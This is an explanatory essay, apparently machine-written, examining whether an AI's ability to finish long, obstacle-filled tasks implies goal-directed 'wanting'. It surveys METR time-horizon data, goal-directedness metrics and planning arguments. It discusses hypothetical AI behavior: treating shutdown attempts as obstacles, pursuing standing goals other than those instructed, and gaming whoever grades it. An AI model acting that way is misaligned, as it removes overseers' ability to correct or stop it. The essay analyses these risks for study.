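# Whether finishing long tasks requires an AI system to want things

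## The claim that finishing long tasks means wanting things

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict and produce text. Developers first offered such models mainly as chatbots, and now also give them whole pieces of work to carry out. In November 2023, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, argued that an AI able to finish long, obstacle-filled tasks will also behave as though it wants things. If Soares is right, developers cannot build an AI with this ability without also making it somewhat tenacious, which may be dangerous. Critics reply that the software and people around a model can supply much of what success requires, so the model need not pursue any goal of its own.

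Soares wrote *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, a short post that begins with an apology for its vagueness, in response to people asking when researchers who worried about AI would admit their mistake. Many of those researchers had expected advanced systems to be "agents", things that pursue goals in the world, but the chatbots that arrived answered questions capably and seemed to pursue nothing. AI at the time was poor at long-horizon tasks, such as novel large-scale engineering projects or a long book series with lots of foreshadowing, and it showed little behavior that looked like desire. Soares argues that these are "more-or-less the same fact". On that view, the chatbots' apparent lack of desires was not reassuring, because it would disappear as they got better at long tasks.

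"Wanting" here describes how a system behaves and implies nothing about feelings or inner states. Soares says that an AI wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it causes that outcome from many different starting setups and despite many kinds of obstacles. He illustrates this by paraphrasing Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but if a blender spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself into an outlet, people might reasonably start to talk about its goals, even if they knew nothing about its mechanism. A system's target is the outcome its behavior tends to bring about, and steering means changing course to keep that target within reach when circumstances change.

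Wanting in this sense also comes in degrees. A chess program that wins however its opponent plays is steering the board toward checkmate, so Soares grants that some AI already had a little of both wanting and long-task ability in 2023, and describes the remaining gap as quantitative and shrinking. Soares links the two because a large and surprising world keeps upsetting plans, and a system that switched targets after each setback would rarely reach its original one.

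Soares makes a separate claim, which he admits has even less argument behind it, that the target an AI ends up pursuing need not be the one its developers trained it on or asked for. His example is human evolution. Early humans wanted good meals, warm nights and admiring friends, and in their environment satisfying those wants led to having many descendants. Aliens watching them might have concluded that humans were aiming to have descendants, until humans invented birth control. A reader can accept that long tasks require some target and still doubt that it will be the wrong one. The post's alarming ending, in which the AI treats an attempt to shut it down as one more obstacle to get around, depends on both claims.

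### Three strengths of the claim

The debate runs together three versions of the thesis, and Soares's wording gives some support to each.

The weakest version of the claim is that the two properties correlate, meaning that systems that are better at long tasks also tend to show more behavioral wanting, with exceptions allowed. The post has "correlates" in its title and hedges such as "probably" and "pretty likely" in its body. Yudkowsky and Soares restated the idea for general readers in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose third chapter is titled "Learning to Want". In the chapter's online companion of the same name, the claim is that building AI able to do sufficiently impressive things "will tend to cause the AIs to want things", which still describes a tendency but adds a direction of cause.

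A stronger version holds that wanting is close to necessary, so an AI that finished hard long tasks without it would be very surprising. Soares writes that such an AI would be "a contradiction—or at least an extreme surprise", and the "extreme surprise" half of that phrase expresses this version. *The Problem*, a later statement of MIRI's case, similarly calls goal-oriented behavior "very close to necessary" for superhuman AI. It gives two ingredients, the machinery to strategize, adapt and anticipate obstacles, and a disposition to deploy that machinery readily on a wide range of tasks. The disposition is more contestable. An AI might be very persistent on its current job but stop once the job is over, and it would still meet Soares's definition of wanting for that job's outcome.

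In the strongest version of the claim, finishing long tasks and wanting things are the same property. "Contradiction" belongs to this version, as do Soares's "two sides of the same coin" and the remark that the connection feels "almost tautological". MIRI is blunter, and calls goal-oriented behavior and the solving of long-horizon problems "essentially the same thing". This version is very hard to refute, because an AI that reliably finishes long tasks despite obstacles has, by definition, brought about an outcome despite obstacles. For the same reason, it carries little information. It would also be true of an office full of clerks following a checklist, if the office as a whole got the job done, whether or not any clerk cared about the result.

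Soares and MIRI both move between these versions within a page or so, which has made it hard to agree or disagree with them. One reviewer of *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* complained that it was unclear about what it was arguing for or against, and voted against honoring it among the best posts of its year. The reviewer still found a useful point in it. Language models don't try hard to accomplish long-term goals on their own, and a person worried about AI may be glad of that. An investor who hopes for an AI that can found and run a company regrets it and is paying people to change it.

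The correlational version, at least, yields MIRI's prediction that AI will appear more goal-oriented as it gets better at long tasks. MIRI cites as an early sign OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model trained to reason at length before answering, which it describes as more tenacious than its predecessors. MIRI's clearest example of wanting is an older kind of program, the chess engine Stockfish, which keeps playing to win whatever its opponent does but drops any plan as soon as it stops working. Because Stockfish's goal lies entirely within a chess game, it is better evidence that wanting and skill go together than that wanting spreads from one activity to others.

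### What makes a task long

"Long" can refer to the time a task takes, the number of steps in it, or the variety of obstacles along the way. Tasks are often long in one sense but not another. Running an overnight computation with one command takes many hours but only one step. A chess game takes dozens of moves against an opponent, but every obstacle arises within fixed rules. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, notes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that a thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them at the same time. METR's typical multi-hour task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

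Researchers who build AI systems usually measure a task's length in steps. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, defines a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions, actions or environment interactions it requires. It distinguishes this from how much text a model can take in at once and from whether a system remembers anything between sessions. For Soares's argument, however, the obstacles matter most. A thousand steps that somebody could have written down in advance require stamina and accuracy but little steering. The dispute is about tasks that take many dependent steps and involve obstacles nobody foresaw.

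Most systems that attempt such tasks today are language-model agents. An agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads a description of the task, chooses an action such as running a command or editing a file, reads the result, and chooses again. It stops when it judges the task finished or reaches its limit on time or computing.

The scaffold, or harness, is the ordinary software that runs this loop, prompts the model, stores its notes, operates its tools and starts retries. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a scaffold in which a manager chooses each subtask, an executor carries it out and an auditor with read-only access inspects the result. With the same model in all three roles, this scaffold raised the pass rate on a set of computer tasks from 51.8% to 80.7%.

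Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it attempt a task many times and adjusting it so that the kinds of action that earned high scores become more likely. It has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, but it is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

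### How long a task AI can now finish

METR introduced the most widely used measure of progress at long tasks in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). An AI's time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that the AI completes at a stated success rate. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and security to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs AI agents on the same tasks and fits a curve for the chance of success. In its simplest form the curve is

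P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

The length of task a model can complete depends heavily on the required success rate. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's May 2026 risk report put the best public models at about 12 hours for 50% success and about an hour and a half for 80%. If a single curve fits both figures, β is about two thirds, and halving a task's length raises the odds of success by only about 60%. So a system with a 12-hour horizon at 50% success still fails fairly often at much shorter tasks.

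A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 12 hours, though it is often misread as the time an AI runs. Agents usually work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An AI's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

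Horizons have grown faster than informed people expected. In January 2026, the longest measured horizon was about 5 hours, and Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. Its suite then held around 230 tasks, none over 30 hours long, as METR (2026) explained in a note on its modelling assumptions.

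On 20 November 2026, METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes press coverage reporting that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That rate is a tenfold increase each year. Large engineering work, one of Soares's two examples of what AI did badly, is now within reach, at least for software projects of about a week. METR's tasks provide little evidence about the other example, the book series.

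The trend is more reliable than any single figure. Human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Increases of the same multiple can also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

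A more serious reservation for Soares's thesis is that METR built its original suite from self-contained, well-specified tasks that a program can score, and the models do worse on messier work. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results good enough to use, though Faisal notes that the best model was "borderline above the bar". Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google had released about work inside the companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

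Soares wrote about a world full of surprises, and tidy tasks with automatic scores contain fewer of them. AI systems might therefore do worse on messy work because they lack the persistence Soares describes. They might also lack background knowledge, or training might be harder when good work is hard to define. Time horizons alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, because they record whether an agent finished a task and not how.

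It is still disputed whether finishing a long task requires steering, or whether narrow habits and enough retries may be enough. If steering is required, it may come from the model, the scaffold, or the people who check the work. An agent may hold to a target only while its instructions name that target (a prompted goal), or it may carry the same target from one job to the next (a standing goal). An agent could also do very well at week-long tasks without showing whether it would resist a person who tried to stop it.

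## How to tell from behavior whether a system wants something

Soares defined wanting by observable behavior, so an observer should be able to test for it. The basic test is to put an obstacle between a system and the outcome it usually brings about, then see whether it reaches that outcome another way. Psychologists and engineers used this test long before anyone argued about language models, and they had some of the same difficulties.

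### Persistence and flexibility as signs of purpose

The Bactra Review's piece on *Brainchildren*, a book by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, reprints the classic illustration from William James's *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Iron filings fly toward a magnet, but if a card covers the magnet's poles, they press against it forever and never go around its edge. Romeo also moves straight toward Juliet when nothing is in the way, but if there is a wall between them, he climbs it. James wrote that for the filings "the path is fixed" and whether they arrive depends on accident, while Romeo's goal is fixed and his path can change.

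James also discussed an experiment in which physiologists put acid on the right knee of a headless frog. The frog wiped it off with its right foot. When they amputated that foot, the frog would often use the left one instead. Some of them concluded that the frog's spinal cord was acting for a purpose, since a simple reflex would only have kept moving the right stump. James did not say whether they were right. The case is awkward for the test because the frog passes it without a brain.

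During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but according to *The Birth of Cybernetics* it led Wiener to think of purpose as closing the gap between a current state and an intended one. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow proposed that all purposeful behavior requires negative feedback, meaning that signals from the goal reach the system while it acts and correct it when it would otherwise overshoot. A machine that acts without such signals has no purpose in this sense, even if it ends up in the right place. The criterion is easy to meet, since a thermostat meets it.

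Dennett shifted attention from the system to the observer trying to predict it. The observer can reason from the laws of physics, from what the designer built the system to do, or from the goals and beliefs it would make sense for the system to have. Dennett called the last of these the intentional stance, and held that people are justified in taking it whenever it helps them predict what the system will do. For example, people predict a chess program's next move by asking which move would help it win, rather than by working from the voltages in its chips.

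### Returning to a target after a disturbance

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so when disturbed along the way. The definition doesn't require a mind or an observer. Flint's examples include a crew building a house. If someone knocks down a wall at night, the crew rebuilds it the next day and the house still ends up matching the blueprint. A satellite in orbit is not an optimizing system, because it doesn't tend to return to its orbit after being nudged out of it.

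Another example is a short program that finds the square root of two. It starts from a guess x, then repeatedly measures how far x² is from 2 and adjusts x slightly in the direction that shrinks the error. Most programs fail or give a wrong answer if someone overwrites one of their variables while they run. This one can continue from the new value and still reach 1.41421. Flint says it can recover from any number the computer can represent, but with the settings in the essay, overwriting x with −1 sends the program to minus the square root of two, and overwriting it with 100 sends it off toward infinity. Anyone who claims that a system returns to its target therefore needs to say which disturbances it can survive.

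Flint defines a system's robustness as the range of disturbances it can recover from. A ball rolling into a valley recovers from a push but not from a barrier across the slope. If a capable robot is there to get the ball to the bottom, the combined system recovers from the barrier too. Flint also considers how retargetable a system is, meaning whether a tiny change would make it pursue a different target just as effectively. Changing a few memory registers can make a robot carry a vase to a different spot. No tiny change makes a ball roll to a different valley, and redirecting a tree's growth would mean editing the genes in all its cells. A language-model agent with a prompted goal is highly retargetable because changing the prompt makes it drop one job and take up another.

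Yudkowsky had earlier measured optimization by how improbable the final result was. Flint's definition has the advantage of excluding lucky results, because a system that reached its target by luck would not return to it after a disturbance. Its weakness is that it requires the target set to be "small" but gives no threshold. Readers asked whether a set that left out just one possible state would qualify.

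### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number. Their measure, maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG), scores how well the assumption that a system is pursuing a given goal predicts what it does. Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a small grid. The cheese is on the left or the right with equal probability, and the mouse sees where it is and moves one way or the other. In slightly simplified notation, the formula is

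MEG(π, U) = max over π* of E[ Σ ( log π*(D | Pa) − log(1/n) ) ].

- π is the system's policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation.
- U is a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. It represents the goal under test, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
- D is a decision, Pa is the information the system has when it makes that decision, and n is the number of options. The sum Σ runs over all the decisions.
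- π* is a model of something that pursues U with a certain level of skill. For each level of success that is possible, it is the most random policy that reaches that level, so it assumes nothing beyond the goal and the skill. The maximum picks the skill level that predicts best.
- log π*(D | Pa) is how well that model predicted the action, and log(1/n) is how well blind guessing would have done.
- E averages over what the system really does.

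Suppose the mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. The best model also goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, and its average log probability is −0.50. Guessing at random between the two options gets −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options, and a mouse that wanders at random scores zero.

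The score measures how strongly the evidence favors a goal over random behavior. If the mouse picks the cheese in 16 runs out of 20, the combined evidence favors the goal over random wandering by about 47 to 1. Easy goals score low because many policies do well at them. MacDermott and colleagues tested this in a grid world with a cliff, where they gradually enlarged the goal region and scored an optimal policy for each size. The score fell as the region grew. They also prove that a system scores zero for any goal it cannot affect. Oddly, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behavior is equally unlikely to be an accident.

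### The disturbance test on one task

The following example and its numbers are invented. The job is to add up March's sales and save the total in a finance folder. A fixed script reads a file name from a note, downloads that file, adds up one column and saves the result. Two language-model agents, A and B, get the same job as a written instruction, with the same tools and a few others. Each system makes 20 attempts under each condition.

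| Condition | Fixed script | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for sales total, no obstacle | 20 correct | 19 correct | 19 correct |
| Download tool broken, backup copy available | 0 correct | 16 correct | 16 correct |
| Note names February's file by mistake | 0 correct | 13 correct | 14 correct |
| Unrelated request for help left in the folder | 20 correct | 17 correct | 18 correct |
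| Asked for number of new customers instead | 0 counts, 20 sales totals | 18 counts, 0 sales totals | 5 counts, 14 sales totals |
| Asked for number of new customers, tool broken | 0 counts, 0 sales totals | 15 counts, 0 sales totals | 3 counts, 12 sales totals |

The script does slightly better than the agents when there is no obstacle, so success on an undisturbed task is no evidence of steering. When the tool is broken, both agents usually find the backup copy, but the script stops. The false note is a closer test of what Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had in mind, because a system can recover only if it compares its work with what it is meant to produce. Here, that means noticing that the dates in the file are wrong.

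The script has a perfect record on the side task only because it cannot notice the request. Resisting a distraction is evidence of steering only if the system could have pursued the distraction instead.

Agent A has a prompted goal. When the instruction changes, its target changes too, and it works around the broken tool to reach the new target. Agent B often files the sales total whatever it is asked for, and makes some effort to do so when the tool fails, as a system with a standing goal would. The script also keeps filing sales totals after the instruction changes, but it stops as soon as the tool breaks. Ignoring new instructions can be mere rigidity, so the last row of the table is needed to distinguish rigidity from a standing goal.

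Even then, the evidence that Agent B has a standing goal is incomplete. The agent might have misread the new request, or found the old one in its saved notes. A tester would want to try many unrelated instructions in fresh sessions before drawing that conclusion. Agent A's record is also ambiguous, because a system with a standing goal of pleasing whoever grades it would produce the same results until pleasing the grader required departing from the instruction.

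Failures are ambiguous too. Agent A's seven failures with the false note could mean that it stopped caring about the right answer or that it was not good enough at spotting wrong dates. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes a proposal by Tom Everitt and colleagues for separating the two, which is to measure what the system is capable of and then ask how fully it uses that ability on the task. To measure Agent A's ability, the tester could give it the file and ask which month it covers.

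MEG distinguishes the same patterns in a simpler game, also invented. A red ball and a blue ball are placed at random, one on the left and one on the right. An instruction names one color at random, and the system goes to one side and fetches the ball there. A script that always goes left scores zero for any goal about color, whether or not the goal can also depend on the instruction. A system that always fetches red scores the full 0.69 in both cases. A system that always fetches the named color scores zero if the goal can depend only on the color fetched, because it fetches each color half the time, but it scores 0.69 if the goal can also depend on the instruction. MacDermott and colleagues point out that, in general, the goal-directedness of an instruction-following agent shows up fully only if the instruction is among the variables that define its goal.

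### Whether the label is empty

An old objection to all such tests is that any behavior maximizes some utility function, such as one that assigns 1 to exactly what the system did and 0 to everything else. By that standard, a script, a falling stone and a random number generator all pursue goals perfectly, so saying that an AI pursues goals would not distinguish it from them.

The reply is that a goal should be much shorter than a list of the system's actions and should predict what the system does in new situations better than rival descriptions do. "It gets the right sales total into the folder" is short, and it predicts that the agents will look for another source when the download fails, even if nobody has listed the sources. For the script, "it downloads, adds and saves" is the better description because it also predicts when the script will fail. MacDermott and colleagues apply this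 test in their measure by letting the tester leave the system's own actions out of the goal. If the goal can include those actions, every system that behaves predictably gets the maximum score, which is why they think it would not be very insightful to score a language model on the text it outputs. A measure could also apply the test by penalizing complicated utility functions.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness "cannot be measured objectively". One of their reasons is that the same behavior can fit narrow or broad goals. A mouse that runs to the cheese may be seeking that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just relief from hunger, and each of these goals predicts the same run. They also imagine a mouse in a grid where a black hole has replaced the cheese, so that the mouse ends up there whichever way it moves. Whether it counts as pursuing the black hole depends on how the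 modeler sets up the problem. Adding a second mouse makes the problem harder, because a mouse walking away from the cheese might be bluffing or might just have a poor sense of smell, and working out which requires modeling what each mouse expects of the other.

The score does depend on choices the tester makes, but I don't think that makes the results a matter of taste. Once two people have agreed on the outcomes and the disturbances, they can write down their predictions and find out who was wrong. If they are unsure how finely to describe the goal, they have a reason to run more tests, such as replacing the cheese with other food or feeding the mouse first.

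MEG's dependence on circumstances is a bigger problem for predicting AI behavior, because MEG describes a system only in the situations where someone has observed it. MacDermott and colleagues note that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if an early difference leads them into different parts of the environment. They suggest that deliberately changing the circumstances may separate true goals from goals that merely happened to fit the observed behavior. An agent that has handled four disturbances could still fail when it meets a fifth of a new kind.

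### The chess engine and the overturned board

Chess engines are the standard example of wanting without feelings, but critics have also used them to argue against the idea. MIRI points out that Stockfish never goes easy on an opponent out of fairness or mercy. Critics answer that if someone flips the board over, the engine does nothing. One of them argued in the discussion of Soares's post that either a chess engine wants things, in which case wanting is nothing to worry about, or it does not, in which case a system can make excellent long-term plans without wanting anything.

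*Chess bots do not have goals*, a post replying to MIRI, develops the objection. A trained engine does not protest at illegal moves, set traps for weak opponents or seek out more games to win. Assuming that the engine is trying to win predicts its choice of legal moves well, but predicts its behavior badly anywhere else. The post argues that many utility functions rank legal moves the same way, that only a few of them would produce behavior that looks like trying to win in the wider world, and that nothing in the training favors those few.

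A MIRI staff member who had worked on the original statement replied that chess engines are safe because they have a very small set of possible actions, "not because they aren't pursuing goals". The engine can only output moves. On this view, its inaction when the board is knocked over shows only that it has no way to act. The example was meant only to show that an AI can pursue one goal coherently over a long game.

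That reply is weak by itself, because a lack of available actions would equally excuse the stone that Rajcic and Søgaard imagine, which craves cheese but cannot move. Unlike the stone, Stockfish has a record of steering toward a goal where it can act. It meets every obstacle on the board with a new plan. MEG would give it a high score for checkmate and zero for keeping the board upright, since it cannot affect that. So within the game, the engine wants to win in Soares's sense. The critic's dilemma is still a problem, because this kind of wanting may be harmless, and we cannot infer from the engine what a system with more options would do.

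The post's author later made a better argument, that the narrowness of a system's training matters, not the number of actions it could take. A language model trained to play chess can do many other things, but the author expects that it would get good at the game without acquiring any desire to win or preference for chess. Unlike the example of the overturned board, this prediction can be tested on a system capable of behaving otherwise.

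### Whether computers have preferences at all

*Computers Don't Want* (2025), theoretical computer scientist Lance Fortnow's response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, rejects describing computers as wanting things. Fortnow argues that a computer follows simple instructions and has no desires, however complicated the results. Rice's theorem implies that no general method can determine from a program's code what its output will be like, so he thinks our failure to understand a program is to be expected and is no evidence that it is an agent. He grants that the book starts by saying only that we can reason about AI *as though* it had desires, but complains that later chapters treat the desires as real. He considers any goal-oriented behavior by an AI "a property of its training and not evidence of independent agency".

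Several readers objected. One asked whether human brains do anything fundamentally different from computation, since if they don't, computation can produce things that at least strongly appear to have desires. Another cited Dennett and argued that Rice's theorem supports the opposite conclusion, because if we can't predict a program from its code, we have all the more reason to predict it from its apparent goals.

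Fortnow's objection does not refute the claim that a system wants something in the behavioral sense, because that claim is about what the system does rather than what it is made of, and a goal that came from training can still predict behavior. The objection does apply to a common inference. People observe that an AI behaves as though it wants to finish its tasks, then infer what a being with that desire would do in untested situations, such as an attempt to switch it off. Each such inference is a new prediction and needs its own evidence.

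The two sides have struggled to agree on what evidence would count. In the discussion of Soares's post, one critic predicted, with 70% confidence, that by December 2025 AI would write novels that beat a random bookstore novel at least half the time in blind comparisons. If that happened, the critic was 85% confident that AIs "basically as tool-like as GPT-4" could do it. Another participant replied that the disagreement was almost entirely about what "tool-like" means, and that researchers were many insights away from being able to measure it. The critic thought people could settle a bet without a formal measure by asking a panel of AI researchers to rate how much a system seemed to want things, and leaving unclear cases unresolved. The critic also asked what Soares had based his judgment on when he said chatbots had little wanting, if nobody could recognize wanting when they saw it.

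A panel could probably tell the fixed script from the two agents. It would have more trouble telling Agent A from Agent B if it saw them do only one job, since they behave almost identically until the instruction changes. A third participant suggested a definition of the most tool-like systems that would help here, with two conditions. First, the system has no *unconditional* preferences about the outside world, so whatever it pursues depends on what someone has asked for. Second, a random sample of its behavior should almost never contain a powerful optimizer that resists correction. A tester can partly check the first condition by varying the instructions. The second is much harder to check, because a small sample of behavior is weak evidence about rare events.

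## Why obstacles are said to require persistent steering

Disturbance tests can show that a particular system steers. Soares makes the broader claim that any system good at long tasks must steer, and *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* argues for this informally. The argument is as follows, with one step filled in from an earlier comment by Soares.

1. The world is too large and surprising for anyone to write a complete plan in advance.
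2. So a system that succeeds must observe what happens and replan as it goes.
3. If each obstacle sent the system toward a different target, it would not reliably reach the first one.
4. So a system that reliably succeeds keeps returning to one target, which is behavioral wanting.

### How large a complete plan would be

Suppose a job has 20 points at which the system learns something, such as a test result or a supplier's reply, and each time there are 5 possible results. A complete plan has to cover every possible sequence of results, and there are 5^20 of these, or about 95 trillion. A computer that wrote out a million of them every second would need about three years, and for a job with 40 such points it would need about 290 trillion years. A system that waits for each result before choosing its next action makes only 20 decisions in the shorter job and 40 in the longer one, because it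 can ignore results that didn't occur.

The calculation gives the worst case, in which every sequence of results needs its own response. If the right action depended only on the latest result, a table with 100 entries would cover the whole 20-point job. If it depended on the latest two results, the table would need 480 entries.

In a 1989 debate with another AI researcher, Matthew Ginsberg used his paper *Universal Planning* to attack the idea of giving a robot a table that lists the right action for every situation it could sense. A robot with n yes-or-no sensors can be in 2^n situations. Ginsberg compared the number of possible tables with the number of circuits that can be built from a given number of logic gates, and showed that there are far too few small circuits to implement every table. A typical table therefore needs a circuit whose size grows exponentially with the number of sensors.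 By Ginsberg's formula, a table for 30 sensors and a single yes-or-no action needs about 20 million gates, and each extra sensor nearly doubles that.

Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied that the proof concerns arbitrary tables, and that useful ones are not arbitrary. The same reasoning would imply that vision is impossible, because the number of possible images grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Ginsberg's example of a hard problem was stacking nine blocks to spell "fruitcake". Chapman spent a day writing Blockhead, a program that copies any stack of lettered blocks it sees, and ran it on a problem with 45 blocks. The blocks can be arranged in about 10^56 ways, and Blockhead acts correctly in all of them with a decision circuit of 152 gates. It tracks only the few blocks that matter at the moment. If other blocks are sitting on the one it needs, it moves them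 to the table without checking what they are.

So a huge number of possible futures doesn't rule out a short set of rules. Premise 1 holds when the futures differ in ways that matter and nobody has found a pattern that lets one rule cover many of them. Ginsberg and Chapman disagreed about this less than their papers' titles suggest. Ginsberg accepted that designers can plan for all the reasonably likely contingencies, but held that the system must either replan when something unlikely happens or stay limited by what its designers foresaw. Chapman granted that Pengi, a more ambitious program with the same architecture, couldn't recognize some kinds of novel situation.

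### Replanning when the usual remedy fails

Blockhead also shows that premise 2 contains two claims, one about observing and one about planning. The program looks at the blocks after every move but never makes a plan, and in its small world looking is enough.

One of Ginsberg's examples shows when looking is no longer enough. A person is trying to stack two blocks, but a baby keeps moving the first while the person fetches the second. Putting the first block back works once or twice. After that, the person tries something new, such as carrying both blocks at once, placing the second block first, or shutting the baby in the bathroom. A short list of rules about blocks would contain none of these. The person finds them by thinking about what the blocks are for and why the last attempt failed.

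In *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, Barnett and Gillen (2024) give a more general reason to expect replanning: it saves computation. To take invented numbers, suppose a kind of job has 10,000 possible obstacles, and each job runs into 20 of them. Working out every solution in advance takes 500 times as much effort as solving the 20 that turn up. But if the solutions can be reused, the two approaches take equal effort over 500 jobs, and planning in advance takes less after that. So replanning saves the most on work that doesn't repeat, and a system has little reason to replan during a long but routine job. Barnett and Gillen add that stored solutions don't help with a new kind of obstacle, whereas a system that stores the outcome it is pursuing can at least try to find a way around.

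Their argument is about work on the scale of the Manhattan Project or a cure for cancer. They call such tasks hard, meaning that very few of the possible sequences of actions succeed, the obstacles are new and varied, and people can describe the task only by its outcome. A recipe specifies the actions for making a cake, whereas asking someone for a cake and letting them work out how to make it specifies only the outcome. Nobody can write the instructions for curing cancer, but people can describe a cure, such as a treatment that removes every cancer cell and leaves the patient otherwise unharmed.

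They express the idea of an outcome goal as a formula:

MI(a; g | s) ≤ ε

Here, a is what the system did early on, s is the later state of the world, g is whether the system achieved its goal, and ε is a number close to zero. MI stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing tells you about another. The formula means that once you know how things turned out, learning what the system did early on tells you almost nothing more about whether it succeeded. If there is a good cake on the table, the baker has met the goal of producing one, whatever the method. Following the recipe exactly is a different sort of aim, which Barnett and Gillen call a constraint. To check it, you have to watch the baker, and seeing the finished cake adds almost nothing to what you learned by watching.

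From this they conclude that an AI able to do such science will behave as though it chooses actions to bring about outcomes. They don't think it must do so perfectly or by any means necessary. They compare it to a walking robot that recovers from a gentle poke but not from being knocked over. They also accept that AI can safely do plenty of useful work that is not hard in their sense, such as simple programming.

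Even if people can describe a task only by its outcome, the AI doing it need not have that outcome as its goal. Barnett and Gillen address this gap in the argument by saying that a capable AI must have some way to recognize which actions lead to success. They are right that something has to recognize those actions, but a test suite or a supervisor could do part of this.

### Keeping the same target

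Soares supports premise 3 only with a remark in parentheses, but a simple calculation supports it too. If a system has a 95% chance of keeping its target through each obstacle and never recovers a lost target, it will keep the target through 20 obstacles only 36% of the time. To do so 90% of the time, it needs about a 99.5% chance at each obstacle. A system that often strayed but always came back could also succeed. The ability to return to the target is what matters, and a note reminding the system of its target could supply that.

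People do not always need an AI system to reach the original target. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that a staff member asked an unreleased version of Claude, the company's AI model, to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. The hypothesis concerns the "zeros" of a certain function, the points where it equals zero. Claude didn't prove it, but it raised the known minimum share of zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. A research group may be delighted with a result like that, but a customer who has ordered a bridge will not accept a tunnel instead. Premise 3 applies to work where someone has fixed the target in advance and needs that target reached.

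Soares also appeals to human evolution. People keep pursuing a good meal even after they have hunted a prey animal to extinction. Soares thinks it is no accident that evolution produced creatures with wants like this, because having a target that you return to despite obstacles is a large part of being able to hit it.

The example shows that wanting is one way to succeed in a surprising world, but it is weak evidence that wanting is the only way. Plants have spread over most of the planet's land without replanning. Humans are also an unusual case, because evolution selected them very strongly for agency and hardly at all for abstract thinking, as the AI researcher Richard Ngo notes in the discussion of *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (2022), a dialogue about related arguments. He says this is why computers beat humans so easily at chess. If so, human scientists may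 need strong goals to do science more because of how humans evolved than because science requires them.

In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry argues that evolved creatures have drives that stay the same in every context, along with an impulse to preserve themselves, while an AI system's goals are narrow and depend on context. A language model does nothing until someone prompts it. This is a good reason not to assume that an AI has standing goals like a human's, but it doesn't affect the premise about obstacles, which concerns only what happens during a task.

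### Oracles that plan everything at the start

Some people have hoped to avoid the problem with an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. People would ask it for a plan, read the plan and carry it out themselves. Soares argues that if the task is messy enough, the oracle can respond in only three ways. It may fail because it finds no plan or runs out of time and memory. It may give a plan that includes running another reasoning system as events unfold, and people then need to worry about that system's goals. Or it may ask people to report each new observation and tell them only the next move, in which case the oracle is directing the project and calling it an oracle makes people feel safer than they should.

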